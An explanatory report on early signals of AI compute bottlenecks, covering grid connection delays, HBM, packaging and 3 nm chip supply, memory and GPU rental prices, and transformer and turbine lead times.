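# Leading indicators of AI infrastructure bottlenecks: delivery times, grid disputes, export controls and fraud losses

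## What is an AI infrastructure bottleneck, and what makes a signal of one early?

An AI infrastructure bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits how fast companies can bring new AI computing capacity into use. Building that capacity takes chips, memory, electrical equipment, a grid connection, a site, legal permission to trade, and money. One of these usually runs short before the rest. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, can be measured in chips, operations per second, or the electrical power the machines draw. Data center companies mostly measure it in power. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly what a million US homes consume.

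Forecasters care about bottlenecks because growing compute has driven much of recent AI progress. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× per year since 2020. A lasting shortage would slow that growth. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the outcome a forecaster wants to predict. Candidates include delivery times for equipment, disputes over grid access, rounds of export controls and, less obviously, losses from fraud.

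### From order to operation

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe began building in 2024, is a typical large project. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it costs $32 billion, needs about as much electricity as Seattle, and takes a few thousand workers around two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, most of which ($30 billion) goes on IT equipment.

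The chips have their own supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and memory firms make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside it. TSMC joins the processor and memory using its CoWoS packaging process, and server makers assemble the results into racks. A sale abroad may also need an export license.

Meanwhile the developer buys land, gets building, air and water permits, and builds the halls. It orders transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which routes the power and cuts it off in a fault. It also asks the utility for a connection, and the request joins an interconnection queue while engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the load. The plan at Abilene was to start with on-site gas generation and add grid power later.

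Grid work is usually the slowest part of building a data center. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes finished data centers that could not connect because the lines and transformers took longer to build than the data centers themselves. Total lead times, from planning to connection, vary widely by location. The paper lists 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai. Estimates for individual steps come from the same paper, an Epoch AI essay on lead times, and Santiago Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton School.

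| Step | Typical time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year | Epoch AI |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Constructing the data center | 18–36 months | Song and colleagues |
| Obtaining a large power transformer | about 2.5 years | Gallino |
| Grid-side work | 5–10 years | Song and colleagues |

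Much of this work overlaps, so the total time is closer to the length of the longest step than to the sum of all the steps. For example, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models data center power supply, allowing 36 months for a gas turbine to arrive and 40 months to build a simple gas plant. It assumes that 30% of the construction has to wait for the turbine, so the plant takes 36 + 12 = 48 months, compared with 76 if nothing overlapped.

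### The minimum rule

A course page at Stanford describes AI compute as a chain of dependencies in which usable capacity grows only as fast as the weakest link. In symbols, with every input converted into the gigawatts of data center it could support:

working capacity = min(chips, electrical equipment, grid connections, sites, permissions, money)

Suppose a country has chips for 10 GW, electrical equipment for 7 GW, grid connections for 5 GW, and plenty of everything else. It can run only 5 GW, while chips for another 5 GW and equipment for another 2 GW sit in storage. If new transmission lines raise grid capacity to 9 GW, working capacity rises only to 7 GW, because equipment is now the limit. Doubling the equipment to 14 GW then adds only 2 GW, because the grid is again the limit at 9 GW. The bottleneck in chip supply has shifted in a similar way, from packaging to memory.

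The Abilene site was close to a textbook case of a bottleneck. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved in the projects told The Information that the Texas grid operator could power only eight until new transmission lines were built.

The rule should count power from any source, because inputs can partly replace each other. A developer with 5 GW of grid connections and 1 GW of its own gas turbines has power for 6 GW. The rule should also measure power needs by peak demand. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that training produces short spikes of power demand well above the average, and a site must be big enough for those spikes, which leaves part of its connection idle most of the time.

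National totals can also hide a local shortage. Suppose that in the example, Texas has 4 GW of connections and 2 GW of delivered equipment, while Virginia has 1 GW of connections and 5 GW of equipment. The national totals of 5 GW of connections and 7 GW of equipment suggest a working capacity of 5 GW, but Texas can run only 2 GW and Virginia 1 GW, for a total of 3 GW. *Gridlocked intelligence* (2026), from the insurer Zurich, argues that real projects are delayed more by regional grid congestion, water stress and permitting than by any global shortage.

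The rule also applies to individual companies, which may explain why sources disagree about whether financing is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate blocker for the leading labs. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Both could be right, because a lab that investors are eager to fund may be waiting for power while a smaller cloud company that could get the same chips is waiting for a loan.

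### Prices and queues

In the example, one more gigawatt of grid connection would power a gigawatt of chips and equipment that the owners already have, so they would pay almost as much for it as the resulting computing is worth. One more gigawatt of chips would go into storage with the others, so nobody has a reason to pay extra for it. Economists call the value of one additional unit of an input its shadow price. Here the shadow price is high for grid connections and zero for chips, and it falls to zero for grid connections too once they reach 7 GW.

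Newkirk and colleagues estimate this premium by valuing a lost chip-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. A facility with 100,000 such chips, which needs about 131 megawatts at peak, therefore loses about $2.1 billion for every year it waits (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40). In their model, grid power generally costs less per unit of energy than off-grid power, but a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state, while solar panels with batteries take only two years to build. When the value of lost computing is included, an efficient solar-and-battery design that distributes direct current becomes the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. The share falls to about 55% if gas plants can be ready in three years.

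The result depends on two assumptions. Newkirk and colleagues use the waiting times of power plants as a proxy for those of data centers. They also count the $2.40 as a loss, which is true only if the chips would otherwise be running, so it doesn't apply to a company that is still waiting for its chips when the power is late.

Prices in actual markets reflect scarcity less cleanly. PJM, the largest US grid operator, holds capacity auctions to pay suppliers to be available in a future year. Gallino reports that its auction for summer 2027 fell nearly 6,600 megawatts short of its reserve target and the price reached a record. This premium on a scarce input was visible well before that summer. But a slack input can also carry a premium if buyers fear it will run short and pay early to reserve it. And where a regulator fixes the price of a grid connection, a shortage leads to waiting instead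 of a higher price.

For waiting there is a simple relation:

waiting time = backlog ÷ yearly output

A factory with orders for 120 transformers and an output of 40 a year has a three-year wait. If customers order 70 more in the next year, the backlog grows to 150 and the wait to 3.75 years. The factory could cut the wait to 2.5 years by raising output to 60 a year. The wait would also fall to 2.5 years if buyers cancelled 50 of the 150 orders because they were duplicates. Such duplicates are a form of phantom demand, meaning orders, grid requests and announcements that will never become working capacity. Dividing the backlog by annual output to estimate the wait is a form of Little's law in queueing theory. It assumes steady output and no cancellations, so a quoted wait is less reliable when the backlog may include phantom orders.

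### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

In the transformer example, orders rise first, then the backlog, then the wait that the factory quotes to new customers. Data centers miss their opening dates after that, perhaps years later. If the goal is to predict working capacity, the orders, backlog and quoted wait are all leading signals.

A coincident signal moves with the outcome. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because server capacity had not kept up with demand. That is good evidence of a shortage in that month, but it does not identify the scarce input and gives little idea of how long the shortage will last. Lagging signals, such as counts of the chips sold in a past quarter, confirm what has already happened. Whether a signal leads or lags depends on the outcome being predicted.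 Chip sales lag the state of the chip market but may well lead the size of next year's training runs.

A signal gives more warning the earlier in the process it appears. Epoch AI tracks large campuses through satellite images, permits and company statements, and assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. A finished roof therefore gives about five months' notice, and a site where construction hasn't started gives more. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found up to 11 GW of capacity due that year with no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, most of those projects would have to be built much faster than usual to open on time.

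This was a leading signal that announced capacity would fall well behind schedule, but not that capacity growth would slow. Nearly 6 GW, a record, had come online in 2025, another 5 GW was under construction, and Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record.

The four families of signals measure different things. Delivery times measure physical scarcity, when factories cannot make enough of something. Grid disputes concern access, since the power may exist while a utility, regulator or town council delays or refuses the connection. Export controls change what can legally be exported, and they can do so overnight, without a backlog building up first. Fraud losses measure harm from the use of AI. Fraud is not an input to building a data center, so a rise in losses does not by itself lower any term in the minimum rule. It could matter only indirectly, for instance by changing laws or customers'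 willingness to use AI.

### What counts as a stall

A scaling stall is a lasting fall in the growth rate of AI compute below its earlier trend, even if compute keeps growing. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× per year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If a year's sales come to 10 units, growth of 2.5× per year would bring annual sales to 62.5 units two years later, while growth of 1.5× would bring them to 22.5. Sales would still rise every year at the slower rate, but by the second year they would add only about a third as much new compute. Even if sales stopped growing, the installed stock would keep rising as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones.

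"Lasting" is the harder part of the definition to test. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A reasonable test would require growth to stay clearly below trend for at least four quarters, so that such a lull does not count.

Anyone applying the test also has to specify which measure of compute they are using. New compute worldwide doubles about every 9 months. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the training compute of frontier language models every 5.2 months. These rates can differ for years, because a lab can take a larger share of the world's chips or devote more of its own to training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company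 owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data center AI chips. A company that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would quadruple its compute even if the world total didn't grow.

Some forecasts look contradictory partly because they are about different quantities. In its essay on lead times, written when OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The Safety Report expects neither energy nor chip production to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. Epoch AI's guess is about a lab's whole stock of compute, and it thought training runs could keep growing at 5× for another one or two years. The two forecasts disagree about how training runs will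 grow after that.

Growth in the largest training run can also slow for reasons that have little to do with a shortage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a recent gap in very large pre-training runs partly to companies running out of chips, but also to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit the trend reaches around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). Growth in the largest run could then drop even with ample chips, electrical transformers and grid connections, unless developers compensated by using more chips at once.

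## What do chip and memory supplies show?

TSMC prints many copies of an AI processor, called dies, on a silicon disc called a logic wafer. The HBM beside each processor is a stack of layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. CoWoS packaging connects the two through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which presents a public dataset on these parts.

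Each step has few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic production, and TSMC also does the CoWoS packaging itself. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. These suppliers can't expand quickly, partly because the machines for a new factory are slow to arrive. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a data vendor's review of disclosures by 42 companies, found that chipmaking tools now take 12 to 24 months to arrive, up from about 6. SK hynix (2026) expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, citing the difficulty of the newest processes and the time it takes to build plants.

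HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. A gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and the ratio could approach four with the new HBM4 generation, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Unless factories expand, making more HBM therefore leaves less memory for laptops, phones and ordinary servers.

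### How Epoch AI located the bottleneck

Epoch AI estimates what share of each component four US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consume:

share consumed = components those four designers used ÷ world supply

For the top of the fraction, Epoch AI divides chip revenue by average prices to get the number of chips, adds an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplies by what each chip contains. The bottom is harder, and the method differs by component:

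- **Logic:** Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3–5 nanometer processes by estimated wafer prices, then scales up to include other manufacturers. This gives 3.2–3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025.
- **HBM:** It counts dollars instead of gigabytes, starting from Micron's estimates of the whole market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025).
- **CoWoS:** TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025.

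Epoch AI also starts the supply year earlier than the shipping year, because TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The midpoints of the CoWoS estimates and an eight-week shift give a supply of about 580,000 wafers for 2025's chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 580,000–625,000. Prices, manufacturing yields and delays are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly draws a value for each from a plausible range and reports the median result with a 90% interval.

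The explorer shows the constraint moving from packaging to memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC almost doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and they used nearly the whole supply in the second half. They used only about 11% of leading-edge logic throughout 2024 and 2025. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

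Epoch AI separately estimates the four designers' share of CoWoS for all of 2025 at over 90%, and their share of logic at about 12%. The two CoWoS estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods, but the gap is also a hint of how large the errors are. The three inputs rank in the same order under both estimates.

AI chips' share of a supply identifies a bottleneck because it shows whether their designers can still get more by outbidding other buyers. They can buy more logic wafers by paying more than phone makers do. But when AI chips already use almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), designers can only take it from each other or wait for new production lines.

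A high share doesn't prove a shortage, though. Few other customers want HBM, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by the money spent on it, so its figures wouldn't show idle factories. Part of the jump in early 2025 came from Chinese buyers leaving the market after new US export controls, and their departure alone would have left more HBM for everyone else. The case for a memory shortage is convincing mainly because of other evidence, such as reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

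### In advance or in hindsight?

Epoch AI published the explorer on 8 May 2026, with data up to the end of 2025. The packaging bottleneck had eased about a year before publication, and the near-total consumption of HBM had occurred four to ten months before. The shares therefore showed both constraints only in hindsight. Up-to-date figures could give two to four months' notice, because the parts go into a chip that long before it ships, but a publication delay of more than four months uses up all of that notice.

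It wasn't obvious at the time that HBM was the problem. On 30 October 2025, Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that surveys memory prices, expected HBM prices to fall in 2026 because suppliers were competing and buyers held healthy stocks. That was midway through a half-year in which, Epoch AI later found, almost no HBM was left over. TrendForce did predict the shortage of ordinary server memory. By August 2026, *AI infrastructure supply and demand* was reporting guidance for a 50% increase in HBM prices.

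Epoch AI's explorer also includes two predictions, which are a fairer test of foresight. Epoch AI expected memory to stay in short supply through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious constraint as new chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer (3 nm) process. Both predictions look right so far, though the research firm SemiAnalysis had already forecast tight 3 nm supply in March.

### Lead times and "sold out" statements

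Quoted lead times are scarce for AI chips, though common for electrical equipment. IntuitionLabs gives three to seven months for Nvidia's Blackwell PRO cards in early 2026, but the figure is second-hand, and the largest AI data centers are filled with other chips. Lead times are most informative for customers who place an order and wait. The largest customers sign contracts for several years of supply, so a distributor's quote to a smaller buyer is of little use in judging their supply.

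Suppliers' statements that they have sold out have partly replaced lead times as an indicator. SK Hynix said on 28 October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim includes volumes still under discussion, and signed contracts cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also said HBM demand was twice what it could deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which cited Reuters. Some of that demand may be duplicate orders, if customers have asked several suppliers for the same memory.

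The other two memory makers have described the same shortage. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June that the company could not see when supply would catch up, and Samsung described its capacity as limited when it reported second-quarter results. All three have reasons to talk up demand. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.89% on the day of its announcement, which came as investors worried about an AI bubble and a memory glut.

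Securities filings deserve more weight than a company's other statements because lawyers review them. Of the 42 companies in *AI infrastructure supply and demand*, 30 named a supply or capacity constraint, but only five did so in a securities filing. Nvidia and AMD were two of the five, and AMD described an industry-wide memory shortage.

Self-interested statements can still be early and correct. When NVIDIA (2025) published its results that November, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that cloud GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells) had sold out. In October, the price of renting Nvidia's older H100 on a one-year contract had hit a low of $1.70 an hour. By March 2026 it had reached $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs.

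### Prepayments and purchase commitments

Buyers' advance payments and binding contracts are stronger evidence of a shortage than sellers' descriptions of one. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal 2027 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). More than half of the total, $203 billion, is due in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Nvidia also said it might lend to suppliers or pay them in advance to help them expand faster.

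Smaller companies are also paying in advance. Marvell, which designs custom chips, paid $870 million in deposits to reserve wafers and substrates (the boards beneath the packaged chips) and made $1 billion of prepayments, compared with quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion. Micron reported $22 billion in deposits and commitments from its customers.

Purchase commitments point to the scarce input, whereas most price signals only show that something is short. Nvidia, for example, attributed the latest increase in its commitments mainly to multiyear memory purchases. But commitments are measured in dollars, so they grow when prices rise and when contracts get longer. If the price of memory doubles, the value of a commitment to buy the same number of gigabytes doubles too. Nvidia's commitments more than tripled in six months, but that doesn't mean its chip output is about to triple.

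### Memory contract prices

DRAM makers and their large customers negotiate contract prices, which TrendForce tracks by the quarter. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it first forecast a rise of 8–13%, then raised this to 18–23% in late October. Prices rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The next forecast was also too low. In early January, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast of 55–60% for the first quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%, and prices rose 93–98%. After another rise of 58–63% in the second quarter, ordinary DRAM cost about 4.6 times as much as it had three quarters earlier, using the midpoint of each range (1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605).

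The forecasts were right about the direction but far too low. Revisions may be more useful than the forecast levels, since both upward revisions came before the quarter's full rise was known, but these are only two cases from the same upswing.

Price rises have since slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast rises of 13–18% for the third quarter, and Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) reported in December that TrendForce forecast 10–15% for the fourth. The slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the shortage is easing. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half of the memory bought, so recorded prices can't rise as far as scarcity alone would push them. Makers of computers and phones are also reaching the limit of what they can pay. SK Hynix's average DRAM price still rose by a percentage in the high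 twenties in the third quarter.

These figures are for conventional DRAM, so they measure the HBM shortage only indirectly, through the factory capacity the two share. HBM prices can also lag. SK Hynix said the higher value of HBM4 would show up in next year's prices.

TrendForce now expects memory prices to rise more slowly during 2027 and start falling in early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守* (2026). In its pessimistic case, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. It expects supply to keep growing, but several of its reasons for the decline are obstacles outside the memory market: limits on power, stricter local policies on data centers, new US export rules, and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to smaller cloud companies. This would be an example of the minimum rule. If data centers can't get power, their owners need less memory, so its price falls even though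 compute is growing more slowly. In that case, falling memory prices would be a bad sign for AI scaling.

### Hourly GPU rental prices

Rental prices react fastest. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and new ones take months to make and install, so in the short run extra demand mostly raises the price. Long contracts amplify the effect by leaving only a small part of the market open. Suppose a market has 100,000 GPUs, with 90,000 on long contracts and 8,000 rented by the hour. If total demand rises by about 2%, the remaining 2,000 are taken, and the next customer has to outbid another customer.

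The price of renting Nvidia's B200, a chip one generation newer than the H100, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to an index run by the data firm Ornn. The investor Tunguz, who reported the rise, found that the B200's price had jumped at the same time as or after every major model release since September 2025. Such jumps probably reflect sudden demand more than supply-chain problems.

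From January to late October, the rental price of the H200 (an H100 with more memory) rose 160%, the B200's 120% and the H100's 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its source, Ornn. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% from the same source. The two outlets may be reporting different comparisons, since Asianet Newsable also mentions 143%, but as the gap between the actual rent and what it would have been if the chip had lost value steadily over six years.

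Other data differ by much more. Digital Citizen reports that the B200 rose from just under $5 an hour in January to $5.50–5.80 by August, or roughly 10–20%. The data differ partly because prices vary by provider. IntuitionLabs lists H100s from $1.33 an hour on a marketplace for spare capacity, while the median at the largest cloud companies is $7.89. An index can move just because it samples different providers, so it is safer to follow one index and one contract length over time than to compare levels between indices.

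Even an accurate rental price index can miss a shortage when no servers are available to rent. In early September 2026, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental and found none, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. The highest rent on Shanghai Metals Market's index later that month was 87,000 yuan.

A fall in rental prices has at least three possible causes:

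- **New supply:** More GPUs come into service, and customers rent more hours at a lower price. The shortage is easing.
- **Weak demand:** Customers rent fewer hours, and GPUs stand idle. Cloud companies may then order fewer chips.
- **A newer chip:** The old chip becomes worth less because a better one is available. If a new GPU does three times the work for $4.50 an hour, a customer who can use either has no reason to pay more than $1.50 for the old one. Total compute can be growing quickly while this happens.

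Price alone doesn't distinguish these, so a forecaster also needs the number of hours rented and the prices of newer chips. H100s rented for around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, far more than in late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in late 2025 most observers expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Instead rents rose, and by the spring of 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Rising rents for an aging chip are better evidence of scarcity than rising rents for a new one, because chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January.

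A dip in GPU rental prices doesn't always mean the trend has changed. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering, and the published figures don't show why.

Rental prices also don't identify which input is short. They cover a running GPU, including its building and electricity, so a lack of grid connections can raise them just as a lack of HBM can. They can also lag shortages further up the supply chain, because a component shortage affects rents only once the missing chips would have been in service, unless customers anticipate it. One-year H100 rents reached their low in October 2025, when nearly all HBM supply was already committed to buyers.

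The table gives the latest reading for each signal. The delays are approximate.

| Signal | Latest figure | Source | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of components consumed | nearly all HBM, second half of 2025 | Epoch AI | over 4 months | high whenever there are few other buyers |
| Quoted chip lead time | 3–7 months, early 2026 | IntuitionLabs | irregular | excludes the largest buyers |
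| "Sold out" statements | DRAM and HBM through 2029 | Korea JoongAng Daily | 4 weeks after the quarter | sellers gain from reports of scarcity |
| Purchase commitments | $390 billion (Nvidia), October 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 3 weeks after the quarter | price rises and longer contracts inflate them |
| DRAM contract prices | +10–15% forecast, fourth quarter of 2026 | Megaobzor | forecast early, outcome about a week after the quarter | contract limits hold them down |
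| GPU rental prices | H200 up 160% since January, late October 2026 | Asianet Newsable | a day for some indices | small, uneven market |

### Has 3 nm logic become the next limit?

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all rely on TSMC's 3 nm process. The Decoder reported a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That forecast is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11%, which covers only four designers, a broader group of processes and the two previous years. But it does mean that the AI industry is losing the slack that made the supply of logic chips a less severe constraint.

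TSMC's 3 nm process is short of capacity. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that TSMC had raised output to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month and still couldn't meet demand. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that 3 nm, the newer 2 nm process and packaging were all short of capacity. TSMC plans another 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, but production there is not due to start until the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44%* (2026).

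For now, the AI industry could still take over some of the chip capacity that phone makers use. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. If AI's share of 3 nm output does reach 86% in 2027, only 14% will be left to reallocate.

Memory still looks tighter. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, but the same number of memory dies could supply up to 50% more GPUs (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5). Nvidia would also pay 10–20% more per gigabit for the shorter stacks. The change would make little sense if Nvidia expected to run out of logic first, since every extra GPU also needs logic and packaging. This is only a report of a plan under consideration, but it is the most direct evidence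 of which input limits Nvidia.

Prices and profits also suggest that memory is the binding constraint. DRAM prices rose several-fold within a year, while the expected increase for 3 nm logic wafers was 15%. Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 85% in its quarter to the end of May, compared with TSMC's 66.4% in the third quarter. These comparisons probably understate the logic shortage, because TSMC rations capacity as well as raising prices. Maruccia, in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, reports that TSMC directs much of its 3 nm output to Apple and Nvidia, while Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for other companies, struggles to get enough. Logic may therefore already be the binding constraint for Broadcom's customers, even if memory is the binding constraint for Nvidia.

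Packaging supply eased in 2025 but had tightened again by July 2026, so the bottleneck did not simply move from CoWoS to HBM to logic. That month, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. In October the company promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand and left its capex budget for the year at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). *AI infrastructure supply and demand* projects that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026 and stop being a constraint during 2027.

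3 nm logic is a serious constraint but probably hasn't overtaken memory as the main one. The risk of that happening is highest in 2027, after AI has taken most of the capacity that phones could give up and before the Tainan factory opens.

Despite this, chip sales have kept growing. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October was 103% higher than a year earlier, and in November it raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity. In August, Huang had said that supply would limit growth to 70%, while demand would grow by roughly 100%. TSMC has been checking whether its customers can use the chips. It sent teams to the United States to look at data center construction and power supply, and Wei said in October that the cloud companies were ready.

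## What do waits for transformers and turbines show?

The power supply that TSMC's teams went to inspect depends on transformers, switchgear and, increasingly, gas turbines. At a power plant, a generator step-up transformer raises the voltage for long-distance lines. The lines waste less electricity at high voltage, as ChinaTalk's *Gridlocked* explains. A large power transformer at the substation then lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers on the campus lower it again for the servers. A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator, either at a power plant that feeds the grid or beside the data center.

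Transformers, switchgear and batteries make up less than 10% of the cost of a data center, according to Techstrong.it. But a campus that lacks a main transformer may be unable to switch on billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Why supply grows slowly

Manufacturers can't easily stockpile large transformers. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) notes that designs vary with voltage, cooling, control systems and local engineering rules. According to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a unit for a data center can weigh several hundred tons and needs months of testing before it ships.

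The core of a large transformer also needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which is processed for its magnetic properties. Only one US mill makes it, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026). FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) attributes the long waits partly to aging factory equipment. Demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and for substation transformers 116%, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie in pv magazine. Hitachi Energy is investing over $1 billion in US production, but its new plant won't open until 2028.

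Gas turbines have different bottlenecks, which about 70 people from industry and government discussed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in spring 2026. The Vanguard USA summarizes the report that followed in October. Participants pointed to the cobalt, rhenium and other specialty metals in heat-resistant alloys and coatings, and to shortages of workers in precision casting, coating and repair. Many turbines installed around 2000 also now need major overhauls, which take up some of the same suppliers' capacity. After a manufacturer buys new factory machines, they typically take 6 to 12 months to reach planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

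India has similar problems. Mint reports that six equipment makers there say supplies of transformers, switchgear or backup generators are limited. One of them, Powerica, can't get enough engines for its generators.

### Averages, maximums and old surveys

The most widely quoted transformer waits come from a Wood Mackenzie survey of orders by utilities and developers in the second quarter of 2025, which found averages of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units. Global Data Center Hub still presented both figures as current in late August 2026, under a headline about a four-year wait. The headline figure comes from PwC analysts, who gave four years as the longest wait for high-capacity units, not the average.

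Comparing an average with a maximum can create a false trend or hide a real one. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from a US government advisory council, includes a wait of 120 weeks, which it presumes was the extreme end of the range. Comparing that figure with the 128-week average from a year later would suggest that waits had barely changed, when the average may have risen a lot.

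Turbine figures have the same problem. The US Department of Energy (DOE) wrote in late 2025 that waits had grown from 2–3 years to "as many as seven years", which compares a typical range with a maximum.

| Equipment | Wait | Date | Type of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks | second quarter of 2025 | survey average (Wood Mackenzie) | Global Data Center Hub |
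| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks | second quarter of 2025 | survey average (Wood Mackenzie) | Global Data Center Hub |
| High-capacity transformers | 4 years | May 2026 | maximum (PwC) | pv magazine |
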